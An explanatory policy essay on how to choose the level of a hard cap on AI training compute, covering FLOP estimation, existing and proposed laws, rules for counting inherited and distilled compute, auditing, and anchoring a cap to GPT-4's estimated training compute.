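# How to choose the level of a hard cap on AI training compute

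## What a training-compute cap is and how compute is measured

A training-compute cap forbids anyone to train an AI model with more than a stated number of arithmetic operations. Its advocates want to prevent, or at least delay, AI systems that people could use to cause mass harm or that could escape human control. Many of them worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Training a leading model occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, so a cap on operations also limits the use of physical hardware, which inspectors can look for. Proposed caps range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

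This thousandfold spread comes partly from different aims and partly from different ways of calculating the number. Whoever picks a cap has to decide what it should prevent and which operations count towards it. They then need a starting figure, either from an existing model or from an estimate of how much compute a dangerous capability needs. They have to correct this figure for continuing improvements in training methods, and usually add a margin for error. They also need to consider whether anyone could detect a violation, because otherwise the cap is of little use.

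### Counting the operations

"Compute" means computing work. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so 10^24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros. Each step up in the exponent multiplies the total by ten, so a cap of 10^26 FLOP allows a hundred times as much training compute as a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

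For most language models a short formula gives a fair estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To predict one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. The training program then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes roughly twice as many operations, or 4N. The total is 6N per token.

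Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, the dimensions of the Llama 3 70B model that Meta released in 2024:

C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This run would break a cap of 10^24 and stay under a cap of 10^25.

The European Commission (2025) gives companies the same formula in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, but cautions that it suits large "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. For a model that sends each token through only some of its parameters, N should count only those. Two of the Commission's worked examples show why parameter count alone would make a poor limit. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while a model with only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion tokens comes to 1.3 × 10^23.

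### From FLOP to chips and days

An inspector who knows neither N nor D can calculate total training compute from the hardware. This requires distinguishing FLOP, the total number of operations, from FLOP/s, the number of operations a chip or cluster performs each second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares total compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP/s is the car's speed.

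The usual yardstick for speed is Nvidia's H100 chip, which can in theory perform 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, or about 10^15 FLOP/s. Analysts express other hardware in H100-equivalents, so that a chip twice as fast counts as two. No chip keeps up its theoretical speed through a training run, because it has to wait for data from memory, for results from other chips, and sometimes for an engineer to restart a failed job. Utilisation is the share of the theoretical speed that a run actually achieves. The Commission assumes 50% in its examples, and many large runs manage less. The conversion is then:

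training compute = number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

At 50% utilisation, one H100 performs about 4.27 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. The 70-billion-parameter model above needs 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 147,000 H100-days. That is 147 days on a thousand chips or 15 days on ten thousand. The same calculation can convert the range of proposed caps into training times.

| Training compute | H100-days | On 1,000 H100s | On 10,000 H100s | On 100,000 H100s |
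|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 23,400 | 23 days | 2.3 days | 6 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 234,000 | 234 days | 23 days | 2.3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.34 million | 6.4 years | 234 days | 23 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 23.4 million | 64 years | 6.4 years | 234 days |

These times assume 50% utilisation; at 30%, each would be two thirds longer. A cap on total FLOP does not limit how fast a developer can use compute, so one with ten times the chips reaches the cap in a tenth of the time.

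The Commission accepts any method of estimating training compute that a company believes is accurate to within 30%. This error is small compared with the thousandfold disagreement over where to set the cap, but a developer who trained right up to a legal limit could use it to hide a good deal of extra compute.

The formulas don't specify which computation to include in the total. A model first goes through pretraining, usually the largest stage, in which it learns to predict text. Post-training then uses reinforcement learning and other methods to turn the pretrained model into a capable assistant or agent. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. *The role of compute thresholds* notes that there is no agreed standard for "training compute" and that most published estimates cover only the final pretraining run. The AI Act counts more broadly, and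 the choice of counting rule can determine whether a model exceeds a cap.

Inference affects how well a training cap works, even if the cap doesn't count it. A single answer takes very little compute, but a popular service can use far more over its lifetime than its model took to train. Developers can also improve results by letting a model work longer on each problem. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives this as one reason why the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened, with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model as an example. Another reason it gives is training on text that other models have generated. A developer who has reached a training cap can therefore still gain some capability by using more compute at inference, and whoever sets the cap has to allow for that.

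### Bans, licences and reporting duties

The consequences of exceeding a FLOP figure set in law depend on the type of rule. Under a hard cap, training above the figure is illegal. A monitored or licensed tier allows it only with oversight or permission. A reporting threshold also allows it, but triggers duties such as disclosure or testing. Some proposals combine a hard cap with a monitored tier below it, so readers need to know which rule a quoted figure belongs to.

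The compute figures now in law are reporting thresholds. Under Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure, according to Erben and colleagues. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

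California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers whose models exceed it must publish information about their new models and report serious safety incidents, and the largest must also publish a safety framework. Congress could override the law. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, reports that in June 2026 two House members, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, were circulating a draft Great American AI Act that would override state laws on AI model development for three years. In July they introduced part of the draft as a bill that would require audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

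The closest American example of a monitored tier is a 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a federal testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new threshold, but Congress would have to approve it.

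No government is known to have adopted a hard cap as of early December 2026, but one US bill comes close. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced on 23 September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would immediately pause work on "advanced" AI systems. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill's section-by-section summary defines these as systems whose training took at least 10^25 operations. The pause would last until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules in place. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. In effect, 10^25 operations would be a temporary hard cap and then the level at which licensing begins.

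For the bill's permanent ban, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, instead defines superintelligence by what a system can do and gives no compute figure. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to an Associated Press report published by Fortune as *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). In Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

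Other bills that sound similar would not limit training runs. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, U.S. Senate, 2026) would halt the construction of new data centres. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against a dangerous system, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The United States and China have not announced a compute limit either. In September they agreed on talks about AI's risks and benefits and on a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In November their presidents agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

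### Why limit compute when capability is the worry

Advocates of a cap worry about what a model can do, but they propose limiting compute because it can be estimated before training. A developer knows roughly how much compute a run will take when it books the chips, but learns what the model can do only by testing it afterwards. By then the model exists, and someone may steal it or use it. A direct ban on dangerous abilities could punish the developer at that point, but it would be too late to prevent the model from being created.

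A model's capabilities are hard to forecast because they do not grow as smoothly as compute. Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas, predict fairly well how a model's average error at predicting text falls as compute rises, but they predict particular skills much less well. *The role of compute thresholds* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when scores jumped. Some researchers reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that a finer measure would show steady improvement. They may well be right, but this helps a regulator less than it seems to, because many dangers are also all-or-nothing, such as whether an attacker's code breaks into a system.

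*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that compute correlates with capability and risk, can be measured early and can be verified by outsiders. It argues that no other proposed metric combines these features well enough to replace compute in deciding which models regulators should examine. More compute also costs more money, so a high threshold affects a few rich companies and leaves universities and small firms alone.

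Yet Heim and Koessler's conclusion is awkward for hard caps. They want compute to serve as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, and they warn against using it alone to decide what safeguards a model needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) goes further and argues that compute is too imperfect a proxy for risk to define the conditions "under which a risky activity may go ahead", which is how a hard cap uses it.

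The objection is serious because a filter and a ban fail in different ways. If a reporting threshold catches a harmless model, the developer does some paperwork, tests the model and carries on. A hard cap prevents the model from being trained, so nobody finds out that it would have been harmless. An advocate of a cap can answer that testing comes too late if the model is dangerous as soon as it exists, and that evaluators may miss a dangerous ability. I see no way to resolve this disagreement by measuring compute better, because it depends on how much harm one expects from a model that exists but has not yet passed its tests.

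Erben and colleagues recommend using a reporting threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Such a threshold has to rise as developers train with more compute, whereas a cap meant to hold capability at a fixed level has to fall, because better methods let developers reach that level with less compute.

The number therefore matters more in a hard cap than in a reporting rule. Suppose a cap takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is meant to keep anyone from training a model more capable than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. If the cap is too high, a developer can lawfully train a model well beyond GPT-4, and that model will still exist after the cap is lowered. If the cap is too low, it also blocks models weaker than GPT-4 and any medical, scientific or commercial use people would have made of them. It then applies to smaller companies and university groups too, which gives inspectors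 more sites to watch and more people a reason to evade the rule or campaign against it. Governments can raise a cap that proves too strict, but they cannot recover the years of use lost in the meantime.

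## Deciding what the cap must prevent and which compute it counts

A compute cap can have at least four aims: preventing superintelligence, freezing capability at today's level, freezing it at an earlier level, or slowing progress. The choice of aim affects the cap's initial level and how that level should change in later years.

Setting a cap to prevent superintelligence requires a guess at how much compute superintelligence would take. Nobody knows, so people who share this aim propose very different caps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants to halt the development of superintelligence "until it can be done safely", as Ruiloba Portilla (2026) puts it in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025),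 sets the cap at 10^24 FLOP. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who also wants to prevent superintelligence, sets it at 10^27 in the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals and finds that only four set a hard cap: one at 10^24, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. The other four concentrate on verification and do not specify a figure.

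Freezing AI capabilities at today's level requires no such guess. Whoever sets the cap can start from the compute used to train the best existing model and lower the cap as methods improve. To freeze capabilities at an earlier level, they would start from an older model and have to set the initial cap below the compute used to train it, because methods have improved since it came out.

If the aim is only to slow progress, the cap can rise over time. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher better known as davidad, has proposed a cap that rises slightly every day, so that the end of a pause does not cause a sudden jump in capability. An international board of experts could vote to lower the cap quickly when someone discovers a more efficient training method. Davidad would also allow a training run above the cap if a supermajority of the board found its safety case convincing and every party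 to the agreement consented.

### The running example

The 2027 cap at the level of GPT-4, which is the example from here on, is a freeze at an earlier level. It is based on GPT-4 as OpenAI released it in March 2023, and it has to be enforced with a single FLOP figure.

The cap applies to new training and leaves existing models in use, but developers have already released the weights of models better than GPT-4. One is DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and which MIRI's draft places near the state of the art in August 2025. Anyone can download it and train it further. If the cap counted only the new operations, a small extra run would lawfully produce a model well beyond GPT-4, so the effect of the example cap depends on the counting rule as much as on the number. MIRI deals with this through a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training.

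### Stages of training and inherited models

The narrowest rule counts only the final pretraining run. This rule would have missed little when the EU drafted its AI Act, because pretraining then took 90–99% of training compute, according to a 2025 essay by Epoch AI (a research group that tracks AI) and policy writers at Google DeepMind. That share has since fallen. Erben and colleagues note that DeepSeek put about 20% of the compute for its R1 reasoning model into post-training. Under a pretraining-only cap, a developer would move work into post-training, which often yields more capability per operation. It could also relabel the last part of pretraining as post-training, since both stages use the same basic operations.

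Counting only new compute has a similar weakness, because a developer can split training into runs that each stay under the cap. Two runs at 90% of the cap would both be legal, even if the second started from the weights of the first. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) close this gap by also counting the compute used to produce any weights that a developer merges or uses as a starting point. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have left the gap open, because it appears to have counted fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) only if the original model had already passed 10^26 operations (Pistillo and Villalobos, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, 2025).

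Most fine-tuning is tiny, typically less than 1% of the cost of pretraining, and regulators could not follow all of it. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest ignoring it until it reaches 15% of the original model's compute. They derive this figure from Chinchilla, a set of scaling experiments by DeepMind. Pretraining loss in those experiments varied by about 1% through chance, so a fall of 2% is roughly the smallest that one can confidently credit to extra training. They take loss to fall with compute raised to the power 0.15, which gives the necessary increase in compute:

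0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

A 2% fall in loss thus takes 14.4% more compute, which they round up to 15%. The Commission sets its threshold at a third of the original model's training compute. Anyone whose modification uses more than that becomes the provider of a new model, with the legal duties this brings. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model in the EU's "systemic risk" class and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model.

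These allowances make sense for reporting duties because they spare thousands of developers who make small modifications the paperwork. Under a hard cap, they would let a developer who had reached the limit add another 15% or 33% more compute, and then do so again unless the rule counted all the additions together, as Pistillo and Villalobos propose. A simpler rule would count the base model's compute every time.

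### Synthetic data, teachers and failed experiments

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. The Commission counts the compute used to generate such data if the data is private, including any data the developer discards. A developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used for all 100. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, generating the data took about 25% of the pretraining budget, according to Epoch AI.

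The EU exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. A developer could exploit this by publishing its own synthetic data shortly before training on it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper et al., 2025) also exempts open resources, except those the developer itself recently released.

Distillation is a bigger problem. It trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", so the total compute includes training the teacher, generating its outputs and training the student. The Commission doesn't count the teacher's training, which is often the largest of these. Pistillo and Villalobos describe an "incognito" teacher that a developer trains above a threshold, never releases, and uses to produce a marketable student below it. They estimate that reusing models in this way can reduce compute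 by up to a factor of ten. The evidence for that figure is loose. One set of distilled models they plot needed 60% less compute than ordinary ones, a factor of 2.5, while another model needed 50 times less than its teacher. They acknowledge that few of the underlying experiments were designed to measure savings.

A hard cap would make it illegal to train the incognito teacher, but models trained before the cap could still serve as teachers. In the running example, a developer could distil one of today's models into a student that beat GPT-4 while keeping the student's own training compute under the limit. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest either treating a student as over the threshold whenever its teacher is, or dividing the threshold by ten for distilled models. The first option is safer in the running example because it doesn't depend on the factor of ten, which is uncertain.

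Failed and experimental runs use more compute than most people expect. Denain and Wu of Epoch AI found that final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending. Casper and colleagues would count all of a project's compute except compute used only to reduce risks to society. The Commission excludes experiments that help only through what people learn from them, and Aguirre excludes trial models that a person has judged and discarded.

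Excluding failed experiments seems right for a cap on capability. Suppose one laboratory runs a hundred failed experiments before it finds a good recipe, and another copies the recipe. Their models are equally dangerous, but a rule that counted experiments would ban only the first. This reasoning does not extend to automated search, in which a program trains many variants and keeps the best, because the discarded variants contribute to the result just as discarded synthetic samples do. *Measuring Training Compute*, guidance from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, would leave out discarded branches of a run. Casper and colleagues criticise that exclusion.

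### Davidad's compute graph

Davidad proposes a much broader rule, which would cap the total compute in a model's whole causal history back to September 2021. The total would be counted by extending the model's compute graph, a map of every operation and which later operations use its result, back to that date. If model Z is a fine-tuned version of Y, and Y a fine-tuned version of X, the training of all three counts towards Z's total. So does the training of any model that wrote some of the data.

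A developer can stop tracing at material that is demonstrably innocent, meaning either random starting values or pieces of data that provably existed before September 2021 and are joined in random order. The order presumably has to be random because a powerful model could otherwise pass on some of its ability by choosing and arranging old text.

Aguirre has a similar rule. An earlier computation counts if changing its result could change the model's output, and the auditor should assume it could unless there is clear reason to think otherwise. However, the tracing stops where a person has made a significant change to the input. This stopping point is easier to comply with than a fixed date, since a developer could use recent human writing without proving where every sentence came from. It is also easier to abuse, because someone has to decide how much editing is "significant".

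If either rule is applied strictly, a hospital that trained a small model on a few hundred AI-written summaries would have to count all the training compute of the model that wrote them, and could break the cap with a run costing a few dollars. A workable rule needs a minimum share of AI-written data below which the training compute of the model that wrote it does not count, but none of these proposals sets one.

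### Precision and sparse models

Storing numbers in fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less exact. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Davidad converts operations into "standard FLOP", with suggested weights of 0.7 for a 4-bit multiplication, 1.0 for 8-bit, 1.2 for 16-bit, 1.3 for 32-bit and 1.33 for 64-bit. He would base the final weights on evidence, such as comparisons of loss between models trained identically except for number format. With his provisional weights, switching from 16 to 8 bits lowers the total by 17%.

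Andrea Miotti's 2023 draft treaty, which would ban models above 10^24 FLOP, defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Developers now do most of the arithmetic in large training runs at 16 bits or fewer, so on a literal reading most of a run would not count. The drafters may have meant other operations to be converted into 32-bit equivalents, but they gave no conversion rates. If operations were weighted by their number of bits, the cap would allow 2 × 10^24 operations at 16 bits and 4 × 10^24 at 8 bits. Counting every operation equally, whatever its precision, removes the need for conversion rates and gives developers no legal reason to change formats.

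A rule also has to specify how to count a multiply-add, a multiplication and an addition that a chip performs as one step. Epoch AI counts it as two operations, in line with the usual way of reporting chip speeds. A developer who counted it as one would halve the declared total.

Sparse models cause larger errors in compute estimates. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula C ≈ 6ND gives the correct figure, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, when N counts only the active parameters, but gives 6 × 10^25, about 18 times as much, when N counts all of them. The European Commission's April 2025 consultation draft specified active parameters, but the Commission dropped that wording from the final guidelines when it limited the formula to dense models.

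### One model under three rules

A hypothetical developer downloads an open base model and continues its pretraining. It also downloads a larger teacher model, uses it to write private training data, and finishes with post-training. The base model's makers used 8-bit precision, and everyone else used 16-bit. All the work took place after September 2021.

| Item | Operations | Final pretraining run only | Commission's rule | Davidad's rule (standard FLOP) |
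|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's training | 5 × 10^24 | – | 5 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 |
| Continued pretraining | 2 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| Post-training | 5 × 10^23 | – | 5 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^23 |
| Writing the synthetic data | 5 × 10^23 | – | 5 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^23 |
| Teacher's training | 3 × 10^25 | – | – | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Failed experiments | 4 × 10^24 | – | – | – |
| **Total** | | **2 × 10^24** | **8 × 10^24** | **4.5 × 10^25** |

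The broadest total is 22 times the narrowest. With a cap of 10^25, the model is within the limit under the first two rules but far over it under davidad's. The teacher's training accounts for most of the difference, while the precision weights add less than a fifth. On a strict reading of "causal history", the failed experiments might also count, which would add 4.8 × 10^24.

### How an auditor would notice

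Suppose the law counts every item in the table except the failed experiments, and the developer declares only the 2 × 10^24 FLOP of continued pretraining. A thousand H100s at 50% utilisation would finish the declared run in 47 days, but all of this developer's own work, including the failed experiments, would take them 164 days. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report two estimates, one from the model's parameters and data and one from the hardware, so that an auditor can compare them. The auditor would then ask what the chips were used for during the other 117 days. Casper and colleagues want the law to require an itemised report, which would force the developer to give an answer that the auditor could check against logs.

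Hardware records would also reveal a false claim about precision. H100s are many times slower at ordinary 32-bit arithmetic than at 16-bit, so an auditor can tell from the length of a run whether the developer could have used the format it declared. For a sparse model, the auditor can inspect the code to see how many parameters the model uses for each token.

If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company has a record of its total use. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) notes that this total is an upper bound on any single run, even if the cloud company knows nothing about the work. A customer whose total is below the cap cannot have broken it with new compute alone. But the total excludes compute inherited from other models. The hypothetical developer used only 7 × 10^24 operations of its own, so its cloud records would appear to clear it of breaking a 10^25 cap, because they omit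 the 3.5 × 10^25 operations in the base model and the teacher.

Auditors need other evidence to find inherited compute. An auditor with access to the weights can compare them with those of known public models, since light fine-tuning leaves most weights nearly unchanged. If the model was trained on a teacher model's output, the training files may contain that output, and an outside teacher's owner may have records of the requests. Erben and colleagues also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, and protecting employees who report violations. Strong performance alone is weak evidence, because a better training method could also produce it.

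For the running example, the count should include compute used for every stage of training, for the base model, for generating private synthetic data, and for training any teacher model that supplied a substantial share of the data. It can leave out failed experiments, except those in automated searches, and can treat operations at all numerical precisions equally. Whoever derives the cap from GPT-4 has to count GPT-4's compute in the same way. If they used a pretraining-only estimate for GPT-4 but counted more broadly under the cap, the cap would be stricter than they intended.

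## Anchoring the cap to a model that already exists

The most straightforward way to set the cap is to start from a model that people already use. A regulator chooses a model whose abilities seem tolerable, estimates how much compute its developer used to train it, and forbids any training run that uses more. The regulator doesn't have to forecast how much compute it would take to make a dangerous model. Voters and foreign governments can try the model themselves and judge what the cap would allow, which is much harder when the figure comes from a theory of superintelligence.

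The method works only if the anchor model is tolerable, its training compute is known, and other developers who use the same amount of compute get a model of about the same ability. Several of the best-known proposals since 2023 have used GPT-4 as the anchor, and their drafters mostly took these conditions for granted.

### Proposals anchored to GPT-4

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter the Future of Life Institute published eight days after GPT-4's release, called on all AI laboratories to pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It warned that laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody, including the builders, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". It asked developers and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree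 to one quickly. More than 27,000 people had signed the letter by early May.

The letter contains no FLOP figure, although its signatories clearly had compute in mind. They quoted an OpenAI statement that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit how fast their training compute grew, and replied that the point had come. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) restated the demand as a pause on "models larger than GPT-4" and suggested the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy for a model's power. A larger model is not always more powerful, because a smaller one trained with better methods can surpass it. This mattered little for a six-month pause, when few laboratories were anywhere near GPT-4, but it matters a great deal for a lasting cap.

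PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, proposes numerical thresholds for the same idea. It wants governments to stop developers from training any model more powerful than GPT-4 until people have learned to make such systems safe and to govern them democratically. A model counts as more powerful if it has more than 10^12 parameters, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, or if people expect its capabilities to exceed GPT-4's. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, are exempt. Below this cap, PauseAI would require developers to get an international agency's approval for any new training run above a certain size, such as a billion parameters.

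By the usual outside estimates, GPT-4 has about 1.8 × 10^12 parameters and took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so it exceeds both of PauseAI's numerical limits and would itself count as "more powerful than GPT-4". Setting the compute limit at half of GPT-4's training compute could be a sensible safety margin, but PauseAI does not present it as one and gives no derivation. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters and 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, falls below both limits despite being better than GPT-4. Only the condition about expected capabilities would stop a model like it, and applying that condition requires predicting a model's abilities before it exists, which a compute limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

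Another open letter from 2023, which called for an international AI treaty, named neither a model nor a figure. Its signatories asked for "internationally upheld thresholds" on training compute to prevent an unchecked rise in AI capabilities while keeping the benefits. They also wanted a procedure for lowering the thresholds as algorithms improve, which suits a cap better than a reporting duty, though the word "threshold" could refer to either. The treaty's negotiators would choose the anchor.

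Gladstone AI, a consultancy that wrote an action plan for the US State Department in 2024, recommended that Congress make it illegal to train a model with more compute than a limit set by a new federal agency. As an example, it suggested a limit just above the compute used for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. The purpose was to ease the race between developers. Epoch AI estimates that the largest of the first Gemini models took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice its figure for GPT-4, so a limit just above Gemini's compute would be well above GPT-4's.

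The 10^25 figure also appears in a design for enforcing a pause. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine built-in chip limits, chip tracking and legal controls to prevent any run above a critical level. They prefer compute to tests of dangerous capabilities because tests cannot find failures that nobody has thought of, and because a compute rule can take effect before the capabilities appear. One of them, Joep Meindertsma, works with PauseAI.

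However, Al Ramiah and colleagues would leave the level of their cap to a panel of experts. They mention 10^25 as an "initial ceiling" that regulatory proposals often cite, and add that crossing it would bring closer scrutiny, which describes a reporting threshold or a licensed tier rather than a hard cap. The number was by then familiar from the EU's AI Act, which may explain its popularity better than any measurement of GPT-4 does.

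### Estimating GPT-4's training compute

OpenAI left GPT-4's size, hardware and training compute out of its technical report in March 2023, citing competition and safety, and has never confirmed an outside estimate. Most estimates rely on details that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, published in July 2023 and that appeared to come from a leak. According to that account, OpenAI used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, at a utilisation of 32% to 36%. The A100 is the H100's predecessor and can in theory perform 312 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. With the middle value for days and utilisation, the hardware method gives:

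25,000 chips × (95 × 86,400) seconds × (3.12 × 10^14) FLOP/s × 0.34 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The same account describes a sparse model that uses about 280 billion of its 1.8 trillion parameters for each token, trained on about 13 trillion tokens. The formula C ≈ 6ND, with active parameters only, then gives:

6 × (280 × 10^9) × (13 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI's figure is 2.1 × 10^25, and people commonly round it to 2 × 10^25.

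Taking the low end of both ranges in the hardware calculation (90 days at 32%) gives 1.9 × 10^25, and taking the high end (100 days at 36%) gives 2.4 × 10^25. The error is therefore only about 10% either way if the leak was accurate. The close match between the two methods adds little reassurance, because both sets of inputs came from the same account, and whoever compiled it may have worked out one set from the other. If the chip count, the length of the run and the utilisation were each off by a quarter in the same direction, the total would be off by a factor of about two. A more cautious range is therefore 10^25 to 4 × 10^25.

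These figures cover only the main pretraining run, whereas the running example counts all stages of training. The difference is probably small for GPT-4, because pretraining took 90–99% of total training compute for models of that period. Even at 90%, the full figure would be about 2.4 × 10^25, well within the margin of error of these figures.

A factor of two would have a noticeable effect on what the cap allows. Under the scaling relation that Pistillo and Villalobos use, doubling the compute lowers the loss by

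1 − 2^(−0.15) ≈ 10%

which is five times the smallest improvement that they would confidently credit to extra training. A government could remove this uncertainty without any clever estimation. OpenAI presumably still has its training records, and a law that used GPT-4 as the anchor could oblige the company to hand them over.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Outside estimates are hard to check because developers rarely reveal their compute. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave partial figures for its own compute on 4 December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining losses in reply to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist for common limits based partly on loss. The article also revealed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set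 new performance records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, wrote on the same day that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude and that some of the models had used far less than 10^26 FLOP. Laboratories usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish accepted that publishing them would put Anthropic at some disadvantage but thought the matter too important to keep secret. The totals cover reinforcement learning and other post-training as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, which cites a clarification on X.

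"Most" leaves room for exceptions, which may matter more for a cap than the typical case does. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on LessWrong, pointed out in reply to backslashN that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov thinks the same is probably true of Opus 5.5, a smaller model from September 2026. So the disclosure does not establish that Fable 5.2, the best public model of December 2026, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

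The total also depends on whether the rule counts the compute used to train a teacher model. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 might owe some of its ability to distillation from the larger Mythos 5. If so, including Mythos 5's training would make Opus 4.8's total much higher and could put it above 10^26.

Nesov's own figures show how wrong a well-informed outsider can be about training compute. Before the disclosure, Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The guess relied partly on the price of using the models. A model with more active parameters costs more to run, so one can estimate its size from the price of its answers, an assumed profit margin and a guess at how efficiently the chips work. After the disclosure, Nesov changed nearly every input.

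| Nesov's estimate for Opus 4 models | Before the disclosure | After the disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Precision of the arithmetic | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Hardware | 50,000 H100s | 25,000 H100s |
| Training compute from 6ND | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |

The compute falls by a factor of four. The hardware changes give the same factor, because Nesov halved the number of chips and an H100 works half as fast at 16-bit precision as at 8-bit. At 40% utilisation, either version of the run would take about three months, so checking the run's length would not have caught the mistake. The revised figure is still a guess, and Nesov chose its inputs to fit Anthropic's statement.

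A regulator who used the earlier estimate to freeze capability at the level of these Opus models would have permitted runs four times as large as the anchor's, if the revised estimate is right. Overestimates are the more dangerous error in this method because they loosen the cap, and McCandlish's remark suggests that they are also more common, at least for Claude. The GPT-4 estimate may not share this bias, since it rests on a detailed leak rather than on prices and margins. Even so, the revision is a reason to treat 2 × 10^25 as uncertain by a factor of two or more.

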